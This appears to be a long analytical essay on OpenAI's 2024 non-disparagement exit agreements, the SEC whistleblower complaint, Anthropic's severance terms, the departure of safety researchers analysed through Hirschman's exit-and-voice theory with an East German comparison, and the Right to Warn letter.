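Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, studying how companies and governments should manage advanced AI. He resigned in 2024 and wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI systems generally smarter than humans). He refused to sign the exit papers. TIME valued the equity at stake at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it would have made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had agreed to when he joined, but he took on no new duties when he left.

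Suppose someone in his position leaves with vested units worth *V*. Let *q*, which earlier stood for the chance that the staff would walk out, now be the chance that a leaver who criticizes the company loses the units. The clause puts a price only on speech, since leaving quietly risks nothing and speaking out means losing *qV* on average. If *V* is $2 million and *q* is one half, that price is $1 million.

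For most people, speaking would cost more than *qV*, because losing nearly everything hurts more than twice as much as losing half. Economists often model this by assuming that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. If units worth $2 million are 85 percent of her wealth, she has $2.35 million in all and would have $0.35 million without them. Under that assumption, an even chance of ending up with either amount is worth the same to her as a certain $0.91 million. Speaking therefore costs her about $1.44 million, the amount she would give up to avoid the gamble.

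The price of speaking out rises with *V*, so it was highest for people who had been at OpenAI longest and held the most vested units. They were also likely to know the most about how the company made its decisions. A recent recruit with few vested units would have lost little money by speaking out, but had less information to share.

OpenAI did not need to carry out the threat for it to work. Former employees could not know that it had never cancelled anyone's units, since few people refused to sign and those who signed could not discuss the terms. Even a departing employee who put the risk of cancellation at only 5 percent would have faced an expected loss of $100,000.

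Refusing to sign the exit agreement was harder to explain than speaking out. A departing employee who was willing to break the agreement would have done better to sign it, keep her equity, and risk losing it only if she later had something important to say. Refusing made sense mainly for someone who expected to criticize the company or who took promises seriously. Kokotajlo apparently wanted to remain free to speak.

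Kokotajlo's refusal also exposed a weakness in the arrangement, which could stay secret only as long as every leaver signed. If each of 100 leavers had a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse would be 63 percent. Barry's free-rider problem applies here too, because Kokotajlo took the whole financial risk while everyone who had already signed benefited from the publicity that followed.

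### Altman's apology and the signed documents

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled any vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologized the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity," and admitted that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." No former employee has publicly shown that OpenAI took back vested units, so his first claim may well be true. Even so, the complaint stands, because the threat had been enough to get nearly everyone to sign.

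Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to accept. According to Vox, he signed the holding company's incorporation documents on April 10, 2023, and his was the only name on the signature page, where it appeared three times. Jason Kwon, a senior executive, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago," so some people at OpenAI had known about it for weeks before the first article.

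Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman knew about the clauses. His signature is good evidence that he had the chance to know, but chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers, and he may not have read this one closely. Even so, a lawyer would normally point out terms as unusual as ones that let a company cancel its employees' earned pay. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

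OpenAI soon changed its position. Davies (2024), in *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*, reported the first changes on May 20. Three days later, OpenAI told former employees in a message quoted by NBC Los Angeles that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units," whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones. Under those terms, Kokotajlo would keep the units he had expected to lose.

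Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to disparage the employee. Such agreements were probably more common among senior people, who could bargain over their terms. Some of those best placed to criticize OpenAI may therefore have remained bound.

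At first OpenAI was also vague about sales of units. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work." The statement did not address former employees who had refused to sign an agreement or had criticized the company. In June OpenAI told staff that it would treat current and former employees alike in future sales.

### Why silence told outsiders so little

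When someone leaves a company without criticizing it, outsiders reasonably take this as mild evidence that nothing was badly wrong, but OpenAI's exit agreements undermined that inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 departing employees have serious worries and that 30 of those 50 would speak if nothing stopped them. Of the 70 who would then stay silent, 20 would be worried, or 29 percent. That is lower than the 50 percent among all departing employees, so silence would be somewhat reassuring.

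Now suppose speaking would cost leavers so much equity that only 2 of the 50 worried ones speak. Of the 98 silent leavers, 48 are worried, or 49 percent, so the non-disparagement clause has made silence almost uninformative. But the secrecy clause hides the agreement, and outsiders who haven't heard of it will still interpret silence as they did before and estimate that 29 percent of silent leavers are worried.

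Once the agreements were public, outsiders had reason to doubt every former employee, including those who had never signed one. Someone who praised OpenAI might have been sincere or might have been protecting $2 million in equity. This mattered most for former employees in new jobs where others relied on them to judge OpenAI fairly. One list of former employees that circulated online included at least 12 who worked on AI policy and 6 who worked on safety evaluations.

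Some people proposed that former employees adapt the warrant canary, a statement on an internet company's website that it has never received a secret government order for its users' data. The company removes the statement if it receives such an order. Former staff who were free to criticize OpenAI could likewise say so publicly, and each one who did would slightly strengthen the inference that those who stayed silent were not free to.

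Several former employees responded. One had left before any equity vested and had never signed an exit agreement. Another had signed and said that OpenAI had since released them. A third had signed an older agreement, having left when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit and had no equity to threaten. One former employee had hesitated to say anything, because the company's email ended the duty not to disparage OpenAI but did not clearly end the duty to keep the agreement secret. This person asked the human resources department for permission to mention the agreement, and received it.

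Many others made no statement, but that is weak evidence that they were still bound, since people with no complaints have little reason to announce that they are free to complain. The reporter who broke the story said that about half a dozen former employees she already knew had told her they had been released. She also said that, leaving aside people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email.

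One of the responses also suggests that *qV* was only part of what kept people quiet. A former employee who had signed the release and later worked on evaluating AI models wrote that losing money had never been a consideration. This person had sold the units, and thought critics were restrained more by confidentiality agreements, the wish to be seen as a neutral expert, and the informal ways a company can make life harder for a critic's colleagues. OpenAI's release of its former staff did not affect any of these. A single account cannot show how most former staff felt, but it fits the fact that no flood of accusations followed.

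### Whether the terms were enforceable

There is no public record of a court or arbitrator ruling on OpenAI's exit terms. The main argument against them is that a contract normally requires each side to give something. Clause 1 let the employee keep units she had already earned. If they were hers before she signed, OpenAI gave her nothing in exchange for her silence.

OpenAI could have replied that her right to the units had always been conditional, because employees who accepted units signed grant agreements requiring them to sign a general release later. Critics of the terms answered that agreeing to sign a general release means agreeing to waive legal claims, and that a company cannot add a lifelong ban on criticism years later and still call the document a general release. The critics' argument seems stronger, though that depends on the exact wording of each grant.

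The seven-day deadline was another weakness. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider a waiver of age-discrimination claims, and requires the employer to give them something in return that they were not already owed. OpenAI's release included such a waiver but met neither condition. These failures would not by themselves have voided the ban on criticism, because clause 18 kept the rest of the agreement in force if any part proved unlawful. Some statutes now void such bans more directly.

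Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual." But the threat could still have been lawful, and a departing employee could not be sure of winning a dispute. Suppose she thought the terms were 80 percent likely to fail but that OpenAI would certainly try to enforce them. Her *q* would be 0.2, and with $2 million at stake, the expected cost of speaking out would still be $400,000, plus the risk of paying the company's legal fees if she lost. Private arbitration would also make it harder for employees who left later to learn from her case.

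### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments in the United States, forbids companies, private or listed, to impede anyone who wants to report a possible violation of securities law to it. In June 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, and on July 1 their representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, asking him to enforce the rule. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made the complaint public on July 13.

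*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' side by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, asserted that OpenAI's contracts blocked employees from raising safety concerns with federal regulators. According to Whistleblower Network News, the company's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for disclosures to the SEC.

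That allegation does not fit the 2024 release well. Clause 5 expressly allows the employee to give information to any state or federal agency, and clause 20 has a similar exception. The whistleblowers may have had earlier versions or other contracts in mind. An employee who skimmed the agreement in a week without a lawyer could also have missed the exceptions and thought she had to keep quiet.

They had a stronger case on whistleblower awards. The SEC pays people whose information leads to large penalties, because reporting an employer can end a career. Under clause 5, the employee gave up "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued certain claims on her behalf. It is unclear whether the release covered SEC awards, because they come from a government fund and clause 20 mentioned only recovery from OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company,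 $225,000 for separation agreements in which departing employees gave up such awards.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa and longtime advocate for whistleblowers, raised the same concern. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quoted him on the agreements' "chilling effect" on people's right to speak up and be compensated for it. In a letter to OpenAI, Grassley (2024) asked whether the company had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new versions by August 15.

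A lawyer for the whistleblowers told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. By then OpenAI had already promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses, in response to press coverage and anger among its staff. The complaint therefore did not produce the change, though it may have made the promise harder to break.

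### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic, which had presented itself as a more careful developer than OpenAI, turned out to have used non-disparagement agreements too. At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such agreements and keep them secret. An Anthropic employee replied that he had read his own contract carefully and found no such terms. Another commenter pointed out that current OpenAI employees would not have found them in their contracts either, because OpenAI presented them only when people left.

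Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, answered in early July that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. He acknowledged that it had routinely included such terms in severance agreements, which give departing employees extra money, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June 1. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, he added, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

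An employee who turns down Anthropic's severance money keeps all of *V* and loses only a payment she never had, whereas OpenAI's leavers had to agree to silence to keep what they had already earned. But if she accepts the money and the agreement is secret, her reason for agreeing makes little difference to outsiders trying to interpret her silence.

McCandlish said that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, replied that his had clearly forbidden it, and that the company had since released him. He also asked why Anthropic limited its promise to safety concerns if it now thought the terms were wrong in general. The limit matters because people can disagree about whether a complaint, such as one that executives mislead their staff, counts as a safety concern.

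### What former staff said once they could speak

Some of the released employees soon signed the June 2024 open letter in which AI workers asked for a right to warn the public. On April 11, 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, submitted the request for them. Fortune (2025) reported that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them to the company. Kokotajlo was among the twelve, as was Rosie Campbell, who had signed the 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return.

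Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, added a three-page declaration about the exit agreements. According to Fortune, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the agreements. Markov's view of Altman's character is an opinion, and by then he worked at Anthropic, a direct competitor. But he had worked at OpenAI, and he made a specific accusation under his own name in a court case. Someone still bound by clause 14, which covered OpenAI's officers as well as the company, could hardly have done so without risking their units.

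The release allowed the brief's signatories to criticize the company's structure and its leaders by name. Their argument rested on promises that OpenAI had made to its staff and the public. They still could not disclose confidential technical information, such as the results of an unpublished safety test. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business, but two state attorneys general had also been pressuring it, so it is hard to credit the former employees with the decision.

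### Exit terms in 2026

Developers do not generally publish their separation agreements, so in 2026 outsiders know more about what the companies have promised than about what departing employees sign. The main public statement of OpenAI's terms is its May 2024 promise, which has an exception for mutual agreements. OpenAI replaced its profit units with ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025. This removed one unusual feature of the old system, but employees of a private company still depend on the company to arrange most sales of their shares.

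In October 2024, Anthropic added its own promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. It said that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. This binds Anthropic only loosely, because a company can revise its own policy more easily than a signed contract.

Google DeepMind has restricted exit more than speech. Press reports in 2025 described British employees whose contracts barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year while Google kept paying them. This restriction makes it harder to threaten to leave for a competitor, but it does not penalize criticism. Much less is known about the terms at Meta and xAI.

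These promises don't cover unvested equity, which employees ordinarily lose when they leave, whether or not they criticize the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI in September 2026, before his equity had vested.

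## Safety staff leaving OpenAI in 2024 and the loss of internal dissent

OpenAI's exit agreements made it expensive to leave and criticize the company, but about half of its long-term safety staff still left during 2024. Hirschman's original reasoning suggests this should have weakened dissent inside OpenAI, because the members most troubled by an organization's decline tend to leave first. But he later studied East Germany, where mass departures seemed to provoke those who stayed to protest. The effect at OpenAI depended on who left and how their remaining colleagues reacted.

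### How many people left

The only public estimate of the departures comes from Kokotajlo. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported in August that, by his estimate, about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. He used "AGI safety" to mean research on keeping future, much more capable systems under control, which occupied far fewer people than the safety of OpenAI's current products.

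On those figures, 14 people had left, or 47 percent. Kokotajlo had been gone for four months and published no list, so his numbers could easily be off by a few. A fall from 28 to 18 would be a loss of 36 percent, and a fall from 32 to 14 would be a loss of 56 percent.

Press reports name 13 people who left, close to Kokotajlo's count of 14, though he may not have counted exactly the same ones. Goldman lists eight researchers who left after Sutskever and Leike, the heads of OpenAI's superalignment team. In May, Fortune (2024) had also named Kokotajlo himself, his colleague William Saunders, and Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information, so his departure was not exit in Hirschman's sense.

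An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk," and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's estimate or offer another. Later articles mostly repeated his estimate, sometimes loosely. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, for example, changed "nearly half" to "more than half." More safety staff left in the autumn, but nobody has published a count for the whole year.

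OpenAI was also growing fast. It had 770 employees when the staff threatened to walk out, and Obsolete put its headcount at 1,700 in October. Thirty people were 3.9 percent of the smaller company. If all of them had stayed, they would have been 1.8 percent of the larger one, and the 16 who did stay were 0.9 percent. Hiring therefore reduced their share slightly more than the departures did. These figures leave out any safety researchers among the new hires, so the real share was probably somewhat higher.

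### Quiet and loud departures

The best-documented leavers differed greatly in what they said in public.

| Who left | When in 2024 | Public statement | Type of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | May | Said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI | Quiet |
| John Schulman, a cofounder | August | Wanted to concentrate on safety research, and said OpenAI had supported it | Quiet |
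| Miles Brundage, head of the AGI Readiness team | October | Wanted independence and freedom to publish, and wrote that no developer was ready for AGI | Between quiet and loud |
| Rosie Campbell, a member of Brundage's team | November | Said that changes over the past year had unsettled her | Between quiet and loud |
| William Saunders | February | Said little at first, then criticized OpenAI's priorities in the summer | Quiet, later loud |
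| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | Loud |
| Jan Leike | May | Said that safety had come second to "shiny products" | Loud |

A polite departure statement can reveal little about dissent. Sutskever's warm farewell in May 2024 gave no hint that he had written the 52-page memo against Altman.

Staff also criticized OpenAI more openly after they left. Leike at first announced only "I resigned," then published his criticisms three days later. Todor Markov, whose departure Goldman listed in August 2024, did not publicly accuse Altman of lying until the following April. A count of critics made on the day each person resigned would have missed most of those who eventually spoke out. The exit agreements may explain some of the delay.

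Brundage is hard to classify. He had been among the first to sign the letter demanding Altman's return, and his resignation post focused on what he wanted to do next. According to Obsolete, the post hinted at larger frustrations. His remark that no developer was ready for AGI is a kind of criticism, but it applies to the whole industry, and he said OpenAI's leaders would not find it controversial.

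In early 2025, people who knew many of those who had left OpenAI disagreed about how many had quit in protest. One thought only one or two had. Another counted about six who had used their departures to attack OpenAI's attitude to risk. A third had spoken to many people who had left AI companies because they thought their employers were not careful enough. He said most of them had never criticized those employers publicly, had found the work unpleasant, and had expected to do better research elsewhere.

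These views conflict less than they seem to, because someone can resign for a better job and still use the occasion to protest. For Hirschman's theory, it matters more whether people objected before they resigned. One former OpenAI employee said that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason for leaving and that bad safety policies were not. If policies had been the reason, this person would have raised specific objections internally first. Someone who distrusts the leaders has little reason to do so, because *p*, the chance that speaking up fixes anything, already looks close to zero.

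### What made leaving easy

California law gave OpenAI's staff more freedom to join a competitor than most skilled employees have. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which dates from 1872, voids almost any contract that stops someone from working in a lawful profession. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Companies can still sue former employees who take trade secrets, but a researcher in San Francisco can resign and immediately start work at a competitor.

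Competitors were keen to hire the safety staff who left OpenAI, and demand for AI researchers was still strong in 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one month, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company went public. Others feared that AI systems would soon do more of their work and end their bargaining power. The researchers also told Axios that they cared about computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach.

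A strong job market raises *A*, the value of an employee's best alternative, which makes her less willing to spend months arguing with her managers. It may also attract people who are less attached to their employer. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission.

Google DeepMind's British employees are subject to different law. English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than is reasonable. DeepMind's paid waiting periods were reportedly six months for some staff and a year for some senior researchers. A year is a long time to be away from this field, and a competitor may not hold a job open for that long.

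These clauses mainly obstruct moves to rival developers. They may not hold back a researcher who wants to leave the industry, since she can usually join a university or a government body at once. However, a researcher who spends the waiting period on her employer's payroll is still an employee and has to be careful about criticizing the company in public.

It is uncertain whether such obstacles produce more voice. *Disaffection at Work* (2026), which examines workers in Italy and France, points out that dissatisfied people who are unlikely to quit may turn to collective action or put in less effort. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees took collective action in May 2024 by signing a letter that asked Google to end its military contracts. But staff at Google's American offices, who face no such clauses in California, have also protested against military work.

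Unvested equity deters employees from leaving, in California as well as in London. If the typical OpenAI package mentioned earlier, about $2 million over four years, vests evenly, an employee who leaves after 18 months keeps $750,000 and gives up $1.25 million. A competitor can offer her new shares to make up the difference, but a university or nonprofit almost never can. Unvested equity therefore deters her much more from taking a job where she could criticize all AI developers than from joining another developer.

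Unvested shares also make speaking up inside the company riskier, because employees lose them if they are fired, just as they do if they resign. Aschenbrenner has said that the alleged leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that OpenAI had earlier warned him over a security memo he sent to the board. OpenAI has disputed his account of why it fired him. Whatever the reason, his firing may have discouraged colleagues with a million dollars still to vest from speaking up.

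### What departures do to the number of objections

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 employees are worried about a coming decision. Ten are outspoken, and each has an 80% chance of objecting. The other 20 are more hesitant, and each has a 30% chance. The company can expect 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.3 = 14 objectors.

If 8 of the outspoken employees leave, the 2 who stay contribute 1.6 expected objectors and the hesitant group still contributes 6, for a total of 7.6. The company has then lost 27 percent of its worried staff but 46 percent of its expected objectors. If the 8 had been chosen at random from the 30, the two percentages would on average have been the same.

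The departures may also change how the remaining employees behave. If the shock raises each hesitant employee's probability of objecting to 0.62, the expected number of objectors returns to 14, as it was before the departures. If hesitant employees instead conclude that objecting is useless or dangerous, that probability might fall to 0.2.

| Invented case | Expected objectors | Change |
|---|---|---|
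| Nobody leaves | 14.0 | |
| 8 outspoken employees leave, and the others do not change | 7.6 | −46% |
| 8 outspoken employees leave, and the hesitant rise to 0.62 | 14.0 | 0% |
| 8 outspoken employees leave, and the hesitant fall to 0.2 | 5.6 | −60% |
| 8 outspoken and 6 hesitant employees leave, and the others do not change | 5.8 | −59% |

The last row matches the loss Kokotajlo described, 14 people out of 30. To make up for it, the 14 hesitant employees who remain would need to object with probability 0.89, which would make them more likely to object than the outspoken employees were. Even in the milder case, the hesitant employees would have to become more than twice as likely to speak, so a small reaction to the departures would not have been enough.

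The total also doesn't show how likely someone is to object in a particular meeting. If one outspoken and two hesitant employees attend a meeting where managers approve a launch, and each decides independently whether to object, the chance that nobody objects is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 10 percent. Without the outspoken employee, it is 49 percent. If the hesitant employees' probability of objecting has risen from 0.3 to 0.62 each, it is 14 percent, almost as low as before.

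### East Germany in 1989

East Germany's communist rulers long benefited from the effect Hirschman first described, in which exit weakens voice. Their discontented citizens had West Germany to go to, and the most determined opponents often ended up there, by escape or expulsion. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, which draws on more than 20,000 pages of declassified applications, found that active opponents of the regime were more likely to get permission to leave, but also more likely to be punished for asking. Professionals, whom the economy needed, were less likely to get permission.

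In 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, tens of thousands of East Germans left through it, and demonstrations grew in Leipzig and other cities until the East German government fell. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) tries to explain why exit and voice rose together, since Hirschman had earlier treated them mainly as alternatives. This historical study draws on published accounts, interviews in Berlin, and conversations in Leipzig and Dresden with people who had taken part in the events.

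Hirschman concluded that exit had "ignited voice," a phrase quoted in COMPAS's *Flight and Fight*. Earlier emigrants had left privately, but in 1989 so many people left, and so visibly, that loyal citizens who had never thought of leaving could no longer believe that all was well. The state also looked weak because it couldn't stop the exodus, which made protest seem less dangerous. In Leipzig, some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out. Others answered "Wir bleiben hier" ("We're staying here"), and activists later told Hirschman that one meaning of the slogan was "You won't get rid of us."

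Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim's *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003) examines how much exit it takes to provoke protest and whether too much exit prevents it. A single country's revolution cannot show this, so they compared East German counties, some of which lost many more people than others. They expected departures to encourage protest by showing those who remained that discontent was widespread, but also to hinder it by removing the friends and colleagues through whom people organize. They found that protest rose with emigration up to a point and fell beyond it.

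*Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) developed the argument and described the mass exit as a focal point for protesters. Comparing counties gives better evidence than a single national story, but it is not an experiment. Anger at the government could have caused both emigration and protest in the same places, and a large demonstration could have persuaded some people to emigrate.

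Departures can also lead to more departures. The East German regime let about 65,000 extra people leave in 1984 and 1985, partly to get rid of troublemakers, and officials noted in an internal report that each permitted exit usually produced one or two new applicants. In the following years, attempts to cross the border illegally rose much more in the counties that had lost the most people. People there had learned from their neighbours how to get out, and had more friends waiting for them on the other side.

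The loss of critics may matter long after they have gone. *Exit and Voice: Germany, 1848–1933* tests Hirschman's original conjecture using the emigration of more than one million Germans to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. Places that lost more people in that period later gave the Nazi Party a somewhat larger share of the vote. Eighty years separate the emigration from those votes, so other differences between these places could explain the result, but it suggests lasting damage.

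Pfaff and Kim's finding has different implications for OpenAI's staff as a whole and for its safety researchers. More than 400,000 people, nearly 3 percent of the population, left East Germany between the first protests and the election of March 1990. The 14 departures that Kokotajlo counted were about 2 percent of OpenAI's staff in late 2023, which might be enough to alarm the rest without leaving them unable to organize. But they were 47 percent of the safety researchers, and a group that loses half of its members loses much of its ability to organize. These comparisons are rough, because we can't derive a precise turning point for a company from the one found for East German counties.

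Unlike East Germany's rulers, an employer can also come close to replacing its people, by filling vacancies with those who like its direction. Hirschman cites a poem in which Bertolt Brecht asks whether it would be simpler for the government to dissolve the people and elect another. OpenAI added more than 900 employees in the year after the threatened walkout.

### Dissent at OpenAI after the departures

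OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left, and the AGI Readiness team in October, when Brundage left. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the superalignment researchers moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. But a team has a manager who attends meetings and asks for resources, while a researcher working alone elsewhere in the company has to persuade her new manager before anyone else will hear from her.

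Campbell's departure resembles the East German pattern of exits leading to more exits. When she resigned a month after Brundage, her reasons included his departure, the end of their team, and the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. But a hesitant objector who leaves after the outspoken ones is the opposite of what Hirschman observed in Leipzig.

Kokotajlo described the same process from the perspective of those who stayed. He told Goldman that at any company, the majority and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view. He also said the departures were uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up." He was a critic who had already left, so he had limited knowledge of later conversations inside OpenAI.

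It is hard to show that the departures changed any decision. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out when a model is too dangerous to release. The company may now relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The researchers who had left might well have opposed this change had they stayed, but they might still have lost. Some might even have agreed with it, reasoning that a careful developer gains nothing by falling behind a careless one.

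In May 2024 OpenAI set up a safety and security committee to advise on critical decisions, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. In September it put him in charge of the committee and gave the committee authority to delay a release. The committee could replace some of the influence safety staff had lost, provided employees still bring their worries to it.

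Internal dissent may also have been failing long before most of the dissenters left. When OpenAI created the superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike said when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Employees told The Washington Post that in the spring of 2024 they had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. The company said it had not cut corners. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Sutskever and Leike resigned, so if the tests were rushed, the two most senior safety researchers were still there at the time.

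Kokotajlo's account of his decision to leave also fits this explanation. He had begun to worry about OpenAI's culture before November 2023 and believed that the removal of three safety-minded directors had "sealed the deal." He complained that communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over which research on AGI risks the company published. He regretted only that he had not left sooner. If he was right that people like him were already marginal, OpenAI lost fewer effective objections than the invented example suggests.

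Some evidence supports a less bleak view. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Mira Murati, while chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff. So a senior executive was still hearing the objections, though Fortune did not report how often the researchers won. Murati also left, in September 2024.

General turnover accounts for part of the loss. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained when Murati resigned, one of them on leave. Long-serving staff at a company that had suddenly become very valuable had many reasons to leave, and most of the departing founders had never worked mainly on safety. Nobody can say how unusual the 47 percent loss was without knowing how many comparable researchers left other teams in the same months.

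OpenAI kept recruiting safety researchers, who could have restored some of the dissent. Kokotajlo's estimate covers only staff who were already there. But new recruits may be slower to object than the people they replaced, even if they are just as able, because they chose to join after reading about the resignations and have nearly all of their equity still to vest.

Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought fears of AI threatening humanity were exaggerated. If they are right, the staff who left OpenAI were arguing for precautions it did not need. But their departure would also have left the company with fewer people likely to notice if that judgement was wrong.

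Some OpenAI employees continued to object after the 2024 departures. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, who led a team at OpenAI concerned with its mission, publicly criticized the company for sending legal demands to nonprofit groups that had opposed it. He wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career. Dissent is not easy at a company where an employee thinks a mild public comment could end his career, but Achiam kept his job.

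The clearest case of exit prompting voice at OpenAI concerned the exit agreements. After Kokotajlo refused to sign, OpenAI backed down partly because employees who had no plans to leave were angry. The agreements affected their own earnings and their opinion of Altman, so the complaint united people who otherwise disagreed. Leike's warning that safety came second to products, published the same day as the first article about the agreements, had no such effect. Many of his colleagues were building those products and thought they were doing the right thing.

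## The Right to Warn letter of June 2024

Most of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 did so separately, but on June 4 a few former employees published an open letter together with colleagues who had stayed. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI developers to make it safer for staff to speak about risk. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had promised to drop the exit agreements that helped provoke the letter.

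Thirteen current and former employees signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who had earlier been at Anthropic, still worked at Google DeepMind and was the only current employee to sign by name. The other six, including four current OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

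The signatories wrote that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their precautions work, and that the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They argued that until governments supervise the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements, they wrote, stopped employees from voicing their concerns, "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues." A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also named whistleblower protection as a way to learn more than developers choose to publish.

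Eight of the thirteen signatories had already left their companies, and the other five did not threaten to leave, unlike the 747 employees who had demanded Altman's return. The companies risked only bad publicity by ignoring the letter.

### The four demands

The signatories asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. Meeting this demand would reduce *qV*, the expected loss of equity from speaking out, to zero for former employees and anyone about to leave. OpenAI had already conceded most of this, but other developers had not. The demand did not cover unvested equity.

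The signatories also wanted an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. This would help current employees most, since they risk their salaries and careers as well as their equity. It might also raise *p*, the chance that speaking up works, because a concern could reach the board without going through a manager who had already dismissed it.

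The letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process, so that employees would not have to rely on a company's promise of anonymity. Software can hide who sent a report, but the contents can still narrow down the suspects. If five people have seen a worrying test result, a manager who guesses at random which of them reported it has a one in five chance of being right. If he then finds a pretext to dismiss the person he suspects, an employee who reported the result and has $1.25 million in unvested equity, as in the earlier example, faces an expected loss of $250,000.

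The Right to Warn letter also asks companies to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with the public as well as with boards and regulators, provided they protect trade secrets. The risk of speaking up is mostly social, and it falls on current employees who want to keep working with the people they criticize and don't want to be known as troublemakers. A contract can't create such a culture, so it is hard to say when a company has met this demand.

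Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against current and former employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This demand went furthest because it would cover evidence as well as opinions, protecting people who could be dismissed or sued for revealing something specific they know. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first try a company's anonymous process if it had an adequate one. Otherwise, they said, people should remain free to go to the public.

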